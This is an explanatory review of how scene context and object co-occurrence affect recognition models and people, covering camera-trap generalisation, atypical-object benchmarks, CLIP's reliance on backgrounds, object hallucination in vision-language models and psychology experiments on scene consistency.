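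More pictures from the same cameras hardly helped. In the cropped version, using all the training images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new cameras from 80.6% to 83.4%. The team estimated that the classifier needed about 10,000 examples of a species to be as accurate at new cameras as it was at familiar ones with 500.

Each camera also recorded its own mixture of species, so learning the background helps a classifier predict the species during training. If one camera photographs mostly opossums, the rocks and bushes in its view become evidence for "opossum", but this evidence is useless at any other camera.

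Detectors lost much less accuracy. Two standard detectors had an AP of about 77 at familiar cameras and 71 at new ones. The cameras often took several pictures in a row, and when Beery and colleagues used only the most confident detection from each series, AP was about 85 at both familiar and new cameras.

One likely reason is that the detectors had an easier task. The team describe a box as correct if it overlapped enough with the true box, so a detector had to find the animal but didn't have to tell a coyote from a bobcat. Another possible reason is that detectors have better negative examples, as Torralba and Efros had argued. The same bushes appear around the animal and in the windows without one, so they don't help a detector decide where the animal is, though they can still help a classifier guess its species. The team didn't test either explanation.

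New locations remain a problem in 2026. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which adapts recognition models to British wildlife, calls them a "persistent difficulty" and warns that tests on images from the training cameras overstate accuracy elsewhere. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends testing a model at unseen sites before using it in the field. It also recommends using a detector to find the animal and a separate classifier to identify it from the cropped image.

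The size of the loss depends on how far the new site is from the old ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites two earlier results. One model trained in the United States was 81.8% accurate on Canadian images of the same species, and another reached 90% at 227 camera stations in Gabon that had supplied no training images. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports a much larger loss. A version of CLIP adapted to African camera-trap images fell from 84.8% accuracy in Africa to 16.2% in America. That drop can't isolate the effect of the background, because the species changed too.

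Some ecologists have bigger concerns than new locations. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that research on moving models between sites has drifted away from what users need, and studies how well models work over time in long-running projects.

Camera traps test recognition in places that are unfamiliar to the model but normal for the animal. A coyote at a new camera, for example, is still in typical coyote habitat. A cow on a beach poses a different problem because the beach is evidence against a cow.

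### Unusual company in COCO

Gairola and colleagues looked for objects in unusual company among COCO's 5,000 validation images, which the models they tested had not trained on. They ranked each category's partners by NPMI and called the top fifth typical and the bottom fifth atypical. For a dog, a frisbee is a typical partner and a spoon is an atypical one.

An image counted as typical for dogs if it showed a dog with at least one typical partner and no atypical ones. It counted as atypical if it showed a dog with at least one atypical partner and no typical ones. There were 3,501 typical images but only 389 atypical ones, so the team cut the typical group to 465 to roughly match the number of atypical images in each category. Sixteen of the 80 categories were dropped because they had no atypical images.

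The team tested five families of models. Two were detectors: Co-DINO, which knows a fixed list of categories, and Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever the user names in words. The third was DINOv3, a successor to the DINOv2 network that also learns from unlabelled images. The fourth was CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of it. All the models did worse on the atypical images:

| Model | Score | Typical minus atypical, in points |
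|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, smaller version (ResNet-50) | AP | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, larger version (Swin-L) | AP | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Grounding DINO | AP | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 with a linear probe | F1 | 8.6 |
| CLIP | AP | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | AP | 11.0 |

The fifth family was LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that accepts images, and its gap was within the same range. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

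F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unlike AP, F1 requires a fixed cut-off. Here, an object counted as present if the classifier's confidence was at least 0.5. A gap of 8.6 in F1 is therefore not comparable with a gap of 9.5 in AP, and Gairola and colleagues compare scores only within a family.

The gap's existence is more certain than its size. Of the 64 remaining categories, 28 had fewer than three atypical images. The gap also changed with how strictly the team defined "typical" and "atypical" when they tested a ResNet-50 version of Co-DINO that they had trained themselves. It was 9.2 points between the top and bottom halves of the partners, 3.9 between the top and bottom 30%, 9.2 between the top and bottom fifths, and 4.9 between the top and bottom tenths. If unusual company were the only cause, the strictest definition should have given the largest gap. The results probably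 vary this way because each definition selects a different small set of images.

Using COCO's own co-occurrence counts also affected the result. When the team ranked partners by their NPMI in Objects365 instead, every gap they recalculated on COCO shrank, by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared. They also tested on photographs from Objects365, with about 4,000 images on each side of the comparison. There, the same Co-DINO model had a gap of 2.4 points with COCO's rankings and 4.6 points with Objects365's.

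Even a precise gap would not show that the unusual company caused it, because atypical photographs may differ in other ways. A photograph with both a cow and a clock, for example, might be a wide, crowded view of a town in which the cow is small. The selection rules didn't match the images for object size or crowding. The team also scored the detectors against all the labels in each image, including the partner objects' labels, so part of the gap may come from partners that are hard to detect.

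### Scenes made to order

To control for these differences, Gairola and colleagues built STRANGE-Bench, a benchmark of 5,523 generated photographs. Each shows one object under study, either alone or with up to five partners that are all typical or all atypical. Many of the atypical partners never appear with the object in COCO's training images.

For most scenes, a language model positioned the objects. It then wrote a caption, which the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large turned into a picture. Other models checked for the intended objects and for unwanted ones. The benchmark includes 44.6% of the scenes. In scenes with the same number of partners, the objects were about the same size in typical and atypical company.

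These are the gaps for three models, in F1 points for DINOv3 and AP points for the detectors. "Fine-tuned" means the team continued training the whole network on COCO instead of only adding a linear probe.

| Number of partners | DINOv3, fine-tuned | Co-DINO (ResNet-50) | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the background differs) | −0.7 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
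| 3 | 34.3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

With a linear probe, DINOv3's gap rose from 10.8 points with no partners to 37.2 with four. Crowding doesn't explain the increase, because adding four partners lowered the fine-tuned classifier's score only from 91.3 to 88.6 in typical scenes, but from 92.0 to 48.0 in atypical ones.

The classifier may be adding up evidence, as in the earlier example of cows and camels. A microwave makes a giraffe less likely, and a toaster and a sink make it less likely still. The cut-off at 0.5 could exaggerate the effect, because a giraffe given a confidence of 0.45 counts as a miss.

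Only the row without partners tests unusual places, and the gaps there are small except for the linear probe's. Part of that 10.8-point gap may be due to size, since the lone objects took up somewhat more of the picture on natural backgrounds than on unusual ones. The captions also specified uncluttered scenes with every object fully visible. A lone giraffe in full view is easy to recognise anywhere, so these scenes provide little evidence of how much the place matters when an object is small or half hidden.

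Grounding DINO's small gaps also need some caution, because the team used the same model to check the pictures. They discarded any picture in which it detected unintended or duplicate objects, which removed some of the scenes where it would have made mistakes.

Unusual combinations might also be harder to draw. The team tested this by asking people to list everything they could identify in 200 scenes from an early version of the benchmark. Half showed the object alone on a natural background, and half showed it with objects it never or rarely appears with in COCO. People named the object 98.3% of the time when it was alone and 97.3% of the time in unusual company. On the same scenes, the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

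So the objects were still recognisable, and bad drawing can't explain most of the classifier's 31-point loss. The generator could still have introduced flaws that affect networks but not people. The team gave some of the captions to a smaller version of Stable Diffusion to check whether the result depended on one generator. With three partners, Co-DINO's gap rose from 7.6 to 10.6 points and Grounding DINO's fell from 3.6 to 1.8. Both gaps remained, but the two generators are closely related and may share flaws.

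NPMI seems to be a reasonable measure of unusual company. Without seeing any pictures, five people rated how often the two objects in each of 200 pairs occur together in real scenes. Their combined ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with NPMI, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the pairs.

An object can also be in familiar company but in an odd position, such as a horse above its rider. The generated scenes ignored the usual arrangements of objects, so the team checked whether the DINOv3 probe was worse at recognising objects whose position relative to a partner is usually very regular. They found no measurable effect, but they had only 86 pairs.

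### Polar bears on grass

STRANGE-Bench mostly tests objects in unusual company. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of location, using real photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and removed unclear pictures and ones where the animal was small or largely hidden.

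CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "A photo of a vulture", one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The team ran one CLIP model on all the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal and about 13,000 photographs. These are three of them, with that model's accuracy:

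| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy (%) | Hard background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6 | grass | 70.9 |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8 | tree | 41.8 |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7 | sky | 55.5 |

Overall, the model was 30 points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. That figure is inflated for the same reason as ObjectNet's gap between rooms, because the team had picked the backgrounds on which this model did best and worst. The results for the other CLIP models are more informative. They were also less accurate on the hard photographs, by between 9 and 24 points.

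But these photographs may be hard to recognize because of the animal's pose rather than the background. A vulture against the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree, which is also a common place for vultures, usually has them folded. A flamingo against the sky is probably not in its usual pose either. The photographs therefore differ in the animal's appearance as well as its surroundings.

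A later paper, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), supports this doubt. It describes a method called OCCAM, which separates the object from its background before classifying it. For two of the CLIP models, the accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs stayed at around 10 and 6 points with or without OCCAM, so the background can't have been the only cause.

Wang and colleagues also tested models trained only on ImageNet, which lost less accuracy than CLIP models of the same design. One medium-sized network lost 10 points after ImageNet training and 14 to 21 points after CLIP training, depending on the image collection. This was surprising because CLIP models had done better on earlier robustness tests. However, researchers had often designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, whereas CounterAnimal targets a weakness of CLIP, so each kind of model may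 look more robust on a test built from the other's mistakes.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues found no sign that learning from captions teaches CLIP to distinguish an object from its surroundings. They gave each of nine categories a background colour that usually went with it, continued CLIP's training on these images, and then tested it with different colours. CLIP was no more robust than a network trained on plain labels, even when the captions named the background colour. They also proved, for a simplified linear version of CLIP, that training can lead the model to match a caption to the background if the two nearly always go together and the background signal is strong enough.

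### Does scale help?

Larger models seem to depend less on familiar surroundings. On COCO, the larger Co-DINO detector had a gap of about 5.5 points, compared with 9.5 for the smaller one. The two differ in design as well as size, but Gairola and colleagues also compared models of different sizes trained on the same images. On STRANGE-Bench, the average gap fell from 16.5 to 11.0 points between a small and a very large OpenCLIP model, and from 28.1 to 19.8 between the smallest and largest DINOv3 models they tested. For OpenCLIP, almost all the improvement came before the largest size.

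*From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real images of a category from images that contained only a misleading cue for it. On CounterAnimal, the drop was 20.0 points for a medium-sized CLIP model trained on LAION's collection of two billion images and 10.6 points for the largest model trained on the same collection.

Some of this improvement could be a side effect of higher accuracy, since a model that gets nearly everything right can only have a small gap. Wang and colleagues checked this using effective robustness, which compares models after adjusting for overall accuracy, and found that larger models still did better.

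Some models trained on more images have larger gaps. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion images and the original CLIP on 400 million, yet OpenCLIP's gap was larger on COCO (11.0 against 9.5) and on STRANGE-Bench (14.7 against 10.8). Across three generations of DINO, the gap grew from 19.3 to 21.5 and then 23.9 as the number of training images rose from about a million to 1.7 billion. Gairola and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't narrow the gap. But the training sets also differed in content, and each generation of DINO changed the training method as well.

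CounterAnimal allows a somewhat cleaner comparison, because two of the collections came from LAION. These are the drops in accuracy for CLIP models of two sizes:

| Training images | Medium network (ViT-B/16) | Large network (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| LAION, 400 million | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION, 2 billion | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| DataComp, 1 billion | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| Data Filtering Networks, 2 billion | 14.4 | 10.2 |

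Training on five times as many LAION images reduced the drop by only 1 or 2 points. Even that may be an overestimate. The model used to select the photographs was trained on the smaller LAION collection, so the test may be especially hard for other models trained on that collection. OpenAI's 400 million images gave better results than LAION's two billion at both sizes, which suggests that the choice of images matters more than their number.

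The two collections at the bottom of the table were filtered more strictly, and the large network did much better when trained on them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to data quality. Another possible explanation is that DataComp's builders favoured images resembling ImageNet's. CounterAnimal uses ImageNet's categories, and models trained on ImageNet do well on it, so training on a similar collection may give a network an advantage that would disappear on other objects.

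All the models in these comparisons are openly downloadable. LLaVA-OneVision is the closest to a commercial chatbot. Its gaps on STRANGE-Bench were smaller than those of CLIP and DINOv3 and did not grow with the number of partners, but the team measured them differently, by asking it to list the objects in each image. The leading commercial models of late 2026 differ from all of these in size, training data and method, so these gaps and trends may not apply to them.

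## Why do models report objects that are not in the picture?

Familiar surroundings can lead a model to report an object that is absent. Researchers call this error object hallucination and have studied it mostly in models that describe images in words. Unusual surroundings can have the opposite effect, making a model miss an object that is there.

A model that describes pictures writes one word at a time, giving every possible next word a probability based on the picture and the words so far. Suppose it has written "a plate of food with broccoli and a". Plates on tables usually appear with forks in photographs, and "fork" often follows such words in captions, so the model can name a fork without having detected one.

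How often a model reports an absent object also depends on how well it detects objects that are present. In an invented dataset, 90% of the photographs with a plate also show a fork. A model finds signs of a fork in 70% of the photographs that have one and in 5% of those that don't. When it finds none, the probability of a fork is still 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 74%. If it found signs of 99% of the forks, that probability would be only 9%. As in the log-odds account of cows and camels, better evidence from the object can outweigh the evidence from the scene.

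### The first measurement

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often models' captions named one of COCO's 80 object categories when it wasn't in the picture. They counted an object as present if COCO's annotators had outlined it or a person had mentioned it in a caption, because each source missed some objects. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions named an absent object.

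The most common false object was a dining table, which often came after the words "sitting" or "top". Models also tended to report false laptops in pictures of cats and false chairs in pictures of dogs. When the test captions contained only object pairs that were absent from the training captions, one model's false-object rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

To look for the cause, the team trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the previous words alone. For a picture of broccoli on a plate, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's top prediction was "fork", which the captioning model had wrongly included in its caption. Among several versions of one captioning model, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions. But the language model was trained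 on captions of COCO photographs, so its predictions also reflected which objects appear together in those photographs.

### Asking about absent objects

A practical problem with counting errors in captions is that the result depends on the wording of the request. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaVA, an open model that connects CLIP's vision network to a language model. When the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the picture rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

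They therefore designed POPE, a test made of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 COCO images, with three questions about present objects and three about absent ones for each image. There are three versions, which differ only in how Li and colleagues chose the absent objects. These are the results for InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested:

| Absent objects | Accuracy (%) | Present objects recognised (%) | Absent objects reported (%) |
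|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7 | 93.9 | 16.5 |
| Popular: the most common in the dataset | 81.4 | 93.9 | 31.2 |
| Adversarial: those that most often appear with the objects present | 74.4 | 93.3 | 44.6 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because half the questions are about absent objects. InstructBLIP recognised present objects about equally well in all three versions, so almost all of its drop in accuracy came from reporting objects that weren't there. Some models, including LLaVA, answered "yes" to nearly every question, so we can learn little about co-occurrence from their scores.

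Moving from random to popular objects shows the effect of asking about common things. The adversarial questions then add co-occurrence, while the images, the wording and the questions about present objects stay the same. Li and colleagues ranked partners by raw co-occurrence, which favours common objects, so the popular and adversarial lists overlap and the comparison between them probably understates the effect of co-occurrence. But objects that belong together may also look alike, which would make the adversarial questions harder for a reason other than co-occurrence.

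Some labels are also wrong. An object that usually accompanies the others in a picture is more likely to be present but unlabeled, and a model that correctly reports it is marked wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Among the objects originally labeled absent, 1.6% of the random ones were present or debatable, compared with 7.0% of the popular ones and 9.5% of the adversarial ones.

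The labels of supposedly present objects were worse: 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% debatable. A scooter had passed for a motorcycle, for example. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the debatable ones. These are the numbers of absent objects that one model, InternVL2.5-8B, reported:

| Labels | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 218 | 346 |
| Corrected | 101 | 205 | 302 |

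The count for the random version doubled because the correction turned scooters and similar cases into questions about absent objects. This happened in all three versions, so the differences between them are still informative. For this model, the adversarial version's excess over the popular one fell from 128 to 97, so the apparent effect of co-occurrence shrank by about a quarter. The correction also changed the ranking of the 17 models, and a larger InternVL2.5 model fell from first to tenth.

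### Failures of seeing and failures of expectation

Several benchmarks from 2026 are designed to separate visual errors from those caused by expectation. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked four kinds of question about each image. For a baseball scene, they asked about a bat, which was there, a statue, which wasn't, and a baseball cap, which was absent but fitted the scene. For the fourth question, they asked what logo was on the cap, as if it were there. They chose the absent but expected object for its high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the objects in the picture.

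The model Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about present objects, 97.9% about random absent objects and 86.8% about expected absent objects. It rejected the false assumption in the fourth kind of question only 59.3% of the time. An older LLaVA model scored 54.6% on expected absent objects.

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models generally see well enough and that expectations cause most of the errors. The scores on the first two kinds of question only weakly support this, because a model could answer many of them from the scene alone. A baseball field, for example, makes a bat likely and a statue unlikely. The scene suggests the wrong answer only when the question is about an expected object that is absent, and the fork example shows that poor sight and strong expectations can together produce that error. The result for the fourth question is clearer because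 the picture stays the same and only the wording changes.

Another approach is to erase an expected object and keep its surroundings. *HII-DPO* (2026) calls the resulting errors scene-conditioned hallucinations, such as reporting a sink in a kitchen that has none or a train on empty railway tracks. For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs this way, for example by removing the wheels from under a skateboard. Nine models from the Qwen and InternVL families answered between 38.6% and 64.5% of the questions about erased objects correctly. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the scores of six models on these questions, but it helped eight with pictures of objects that had odd properties, such as a squirrel with quills.

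These low scores reflect the wording of the questions as well as the influence of the scene. Some questions implied that the missing object was present by asking what the wheels were made of, and all of them could mention the skateboard. A language model given only the text would also predict that a skateboard has wheels.

Difficulty recognising objects remains a large part of the problem in Min, Kim and colleagues' (2026) *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, which tests models on several pictures at once. Across 29 models, average accuracy on whether an object was present was 62.4% on easy questions, 51.9% when the scene or a similar-looking object suggested something absent, and 51.5% when the object was small, partly hidden or otherwise hard to recognise. GPT-5 scored higher on the misleading pictures (88.6%) than on the hard-to-see objects (78.4%), while Gemini 2.5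 Pro scored about the same on both (81.5% and 80.7%).

Newer commercial models appear in Wang, Chen and colleagues' (2026) *DO-Bench*. Its 124 generated scenes each contain an out-of-place object and lack a typical one, which the team erased. One score measures how often a model recognises the odd object in a close-up. The other measures how well the model's answers hold up when the question includes a misleading remark, such as "I am certain there is no" followed by the object's name:

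| Model | Close-up recognition | Resistance to remarks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The models differ much more on the second score than on the first. But the second score mostly reflects pressure from the user's wording, so a low value doesn't show that a model reports absent objects because of the scene.

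### What a single object suggests

For a plate to call up a fork by way of a dining room, the model must first get from the plate to the room. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested this step with 2,392 objects from the photographs that Greene had used to count objects in scenes. They covered everything except one object in grey and asked two models to choose among eight kinds of place:

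| | LLaVA (%) | InternVL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact place, whole photograph | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Exact place, object alone | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| Plausible place, object alone | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Object recognised, whole photograph | 62 | 91 |
| Object recognised, object alone | 71 | 76 |

A place counted as plausible if the object appeared there in at least one photograph in the dataset. This rule is generous, since a random guess would have a 50% chance of being plausible for an object found in four of the eight places. The exact scores are easier to interpret because guessing would give 12.5%. The models did best on objects specific to one kind of place, which have a high P(scene | object).

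The background helped InternVL recognise objects but seemed to hinder LLaVA. The test's design may have contributed to both results. The seven wrong options were objects typical of other places, so a model that recognised a kitchen could rule many of them out without looking at the object. When the whole photograph was shown, the question also didn't indicate which object to name, so a model might have picked another one that was there.

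Language models can link an object to its usual place from words alone. Given only an object's name, without a picture, LLaVA's language model chose a plausible place 79% of the time and InternVL's 94%. But some of the association must come from the object's appearance. When the models misidentified the object, LLaVA still chose the exact place 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0%. The wrong names belonged to objects typical of other places, so a model that relied on the name should have done badly.

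### Pictures or words?

Co-occurrence in pictures and co-occurrence in text usually predict the same mistakes, because people write about forks and plates together for much the same reason that they photograph them together. The predictions would differ for things that people often photograph together but seldom mention together. The experiments described here remove part of the input or examine parts of the model, rather than testing such pairs.

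*NoLan* (2026) compared LLaVA's answers to POPE questions with the answers its language model gave without an image. The two sets of answers differed less than half as much when LLaVA hallucinated as when it didn't. The study also found that CLIP's vision network, used alone, could detect objects accurately in cases where LLaVA failed. These results suggest that the language model is the source of the hallucinations, although any model that is unsure what is in a picture might fall back on the answer it would give without the picture.

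Linear probes can show whether a model contains the right information internally. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), a probe on a model's internal features identified whether objects were present with 94.9% accuracy, while the model's answers were 80.8% accurate. The layer that produces the words gave higher scores to absent objects, such as a television or a laptop, that often appear with the objects present.

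But *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite. A probe detected a non-existent bench in LLaVA's representation of a picture of a skateboarder, before LLaVA mentioned one. This was a single example, and the probe may have learnt to associate skateboarders with benches. The same doubt applies to the 94.9% figure, since a probe can use the scene as well as the object.

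Attention determines how much each part of the image contributes to the next word, but its average amount is a poor guide to why a model names an absent object. Average attention to the image seems to be lower when models name absent objects, which would suggest that the words came from language patterns rather than the image. However, *HaloProbe* (2026) found that most of this difference disappears when one separates first mentions of an object from repeats.

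A more direct test is to cover the image regions that receive the most attention. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) did this for false objects that LLaVA reported in 500 images. In about two thirds of cases, the false object disappeared from the answer, and the study attributes these errors to uncertain vision. In the rest, the object persisted, which the study attributes to expectations from context. However, covering a plate could also remove a false fork that the plate had suggested, so the first group may include errors caused by visual co-occurrence. The second group may include errors caused by parts of the scene that were still visible.

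A method for reducing hallucinations provides another clue. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026), in *Mask What Matters*, ran a model on the original picture and on a copy with the most prominent regions covered, then combined the scores for each possible next word:

combined score = (1 + α) × score with the original − α × score with the covered copy

Here α sets the strength of the correction, which makes the model less likely to choose a word that scores highly even without the main visual evidence. For LLaVA, accuracy on POPE rose from 84.7% to 89.5% with random absent objects and from 77.4% to 81.9% with adversarial ones, but the gap between them stayed above seven points. If the extra adversarial errors came only from words, the gap should have narrowed, because the words were the same in both runs. One possible reason it didn't is that the covered copy also hides the plate that suggested the fork,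 so the subtraction can't cancel the plate's influence.

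## Is it a mistake to use the scene?

A model that misses a cow on a beach, or reports a fork that isn't on the table, may have made that error because it used the scene. One could argue from such errors that recognition models should ignore scenes altogether. The scene doesn't make an object what it is, since a cow on a beach is still a cow, and people will use the model in places where the scenes differ from those in its training images. By this argument, relying on the scene is a mistake even when the answer is right.

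### Does the scene make the object?

The first premise is true of cows but not of every category. ImageNet has a category called "seashore", and a model can't recognise a seashore while ignoring the surroundings, because the label refers to the surroundings. A ski slope without snow, skiers or lifts is a hillside. A table is a dining table partly because people eat at it, and in an office the same piece of furniture might be a conference table.

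Even for cows, the premise isn't enough to show that using the scene is a mistake, because a feature can be good evidence for a category without being part of its definition. A black-and-white coat doesn't make an animal a cow, and many cows are brown, but few people would object to a classifier that used the coat as a clue. The objection to pasture has to be that it is an unreliable clue, which depends on the second premise.

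### How much do the scenes have to change?

In some uses the scene hardly changes. A camera above a feeding trough, for example, records the same barn every day. Beery and colleagues' classifier did much worse on pictures from new camera traps, but this needn't worry a biologist who only wants to sort next month's pictures from the cameras that supplied the training pictures, as long as each camera keeps recording much the same mix of species.

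In the invented example of cows and camels, the shape was right 90% of the time and the scene 95%. Let q be the share of animals that stand in their usual scene where people use the model, and suppose it is the same for cows and camels. Following the scene gives an accuracy of q, while following the shape gives 90% whatever q is, so the scene is the better guide only when q is above 90%. Compared with following the shape, following the scene gains five percentage points when q is 95%, and at most ten, when q is 100%. It loses ten points when q is 80%, and 40 when q is 50%, where it is no better than tossing a coin.

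A training set can lead a classifier to follow the scene even when shape is the more reliable cue outside the dataset. In the earlier example of selective photography, cows stood on pasture 80% of the time in the world but 92% of the time in the dataset. If the same percentages held for camels on sand, a classifier with a shape cue that is right 90% of the time would learn to follow the scene, and would be less accurate outside the dataset than if it had followed shape.

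The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Of the 2,000 animals in the original example, following the scene gets 100 wrong, all in unusual scenes. Following the shape gets 200 wrong, 190 in usual scenes and 10 in unusual ones. If a mistake in an unusual scene is k times as bad as one in a usual scene, the weighted totals are 100k and 190 + 10k, which are equal when k is about 2.1. So if mistakes in unusual scenes are more than about twice as bad, following the shape is better even when the scenes haven't changed.

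Missing an object in an unusual scene may well be serious enough to make relying on the scene a mistake. A driver needs a warning about a cow on the road much more than about cows in a field, and an ecologist may be most interested in an animal outside its normal range. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) argue in *Scene Perception* that people interpreting photographs often have time to take a second look and correct a false alarm, but may never look again at an object they missed. In their experiments, an odd setting mainly caused misses.

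### What people see in a glimpse

Those experiments tested people, who are good at recognising objects in odd places. If people use the scene too, it is harder to call using it a mistake in itself.

Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, cites a 1975 study by Palmer in which people identified an object more accurately after seeing a scene that suited the object than after seeing one that didn't. But they saw the scene first, so they could have guessed the object before it appeared.

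Biederman and colleagues showed the scene and the object together. They laid drawings of 42 objects over 17 background drawings to make 247 pictures. In most of these, an object was wrong in at least one way. It could be unlikely in the scene, such as a fire hydrant in a kitchen, or it could be in the wrong position, float in the air, be the wrong size, or let the background show through. Ninety-six students read the name of an object, saw a picture for 150 milliseconds, and then saw a dot where one of the objects had been. They had to say whether that object was the one named.

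The students missed 24.9% of the objects that broke no rule and 45.0% of those that did. After the team corrected for the particular objects, their size, their camouflage and their distance from where the students were looking, the gap was 12.6 points. But that average includes floating and oversized objects. The effect of an unlikely scene alone was smaller, as the team's measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), shows:

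d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a correct "yes", and a false alarm is an incorrect one. The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Someone who can't tell presence from absence has a d′ of 0. The students' d′ was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for objects merely unlikely in the scene, and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size.

In 1998 two other psychologists, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson, argued that the effect of the scene came from guessing. As Davenport explains, the students gave more false alarms when the named object suited the scene, such as a sofa in a living room. Biederman and colleagues had averaged these false alarms with those for unsuitable objects. Suppose people detect 75% of objects in usual scenes and 60% in unusual ones, and give false alarms for 25% of suitable names and 13% of unsuitable ones. Using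 the average false-alarm rate of 19% for both gives a d′ of 1.55 in usual scenes and 1.13 in unusual ones. Using the separate rates gives 1.35 and 1.38, so the advantage of the usual scene disappears.

These numbers are invented, but something similar happened when Hollingworth and Henderson ran the experiment again. They found the original effect when they used the averaged rate and no effect when they used separate rates. They then had people choose between two objects that either both suited the scene or both didn't, so that people couldn't guess the answer from the scene. Again they found no advantage for objects in their usual scenes. In *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint*, they also found that people were no better at telling versions of an object apart when it suited the scene. They concluded that people identify objects independently of what they know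 about scenes.

Davenport and Potter replied in 2004 with a task that did not give participants any object names. They pasted objects into 28 colour photographs, and swapped objects between scenes to make the unusual versions, such as a zebra in a living room and a sofa on the African plains. Twelve people saw each photograph for 80 milliseconds and typed the name of the object. They named 82% of the objects correctly in usual scenes and 68% in unusual ones. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) replicated the effect.

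Hardly anyone in Davenport and Potter's experiment guessed from the scene alone. In 168 trials with an unusual scene, only one answer named the object that belonged there. But this doesn't rule out a subtler kind of guess. Someone who glimpses a striped shape may type "zebra" if it is on a plain but leave the box blank if it is in a living room. Davenport and Potter suggest that people may need less visual information to identify an object in its usual scene.

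Combining a poor glimpse of an object with knowledge of the scene is a sensible way to identify it, whether the scene changes what people see or only what they answer. Psychologists care a great deal about that distinction, but it matters less here.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the usual scene helped. People who saw the same objects on a plain white background named 91% of them, more than in either kind of scene. Davenport and Potter thought the clear outline of a lone object might explain this. Li found something similar in classifiers, which did no better with sky behind an aeroplane than with a plain grey background.

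When people see an object alone, their brains still seem to register which other objects it usually appears with. In *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics of vision*, Bonner and Epstein (2021) scanned four people while they looked at single objects from 81 categories on meaningless textures. The researchers had used the labels of 22,210 ADE20K photographs to summarise, in eight numbers per category, which other objects each category tended to appear with. These numbers helped predict the brain's responses to new categories, most accurately in the front part of the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to scenes.

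In most of that region, ratings of how large and how fixed in place the objects were gave better predictions than co-occurrence did. Co-occurrence did better only towards the front. The study also doesn't show that people use this information to recognise objects, because the participants only had to press a button when an object looked warped.

### When the object alone isn't enough

Engineers used context partly to reduce false detections. A detector that checks windows of every size and position has many chances to be wrong. If it checks 50,000 windows in an image of a street and wrongly accepts one in 10,000, it will report five cars that aren't there. If it uses the scene to limit its search to the fifth of the windows that lie near the road, it will report only one.

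Torralba, in *Contextual Modulation of Target Saliency*, proposed using context to cut down the search by predicting which kinds of object an image was likely to contain, where, and at what size. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* bases such predictions on simple features measured across the whole image, so the system doesn't have to recognise any other object first. Torralba himself later worried, with Efros, about boat classifiers that rely on water.

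The two positions are compatible, but the benefit depends on how the detector uses the prediction. If it never checks windows where a car is unlikely, it will miss a car on a roof, however clear the car is. If it requires stronger evidence in those windows, it can still find the car and will reject most false detections.

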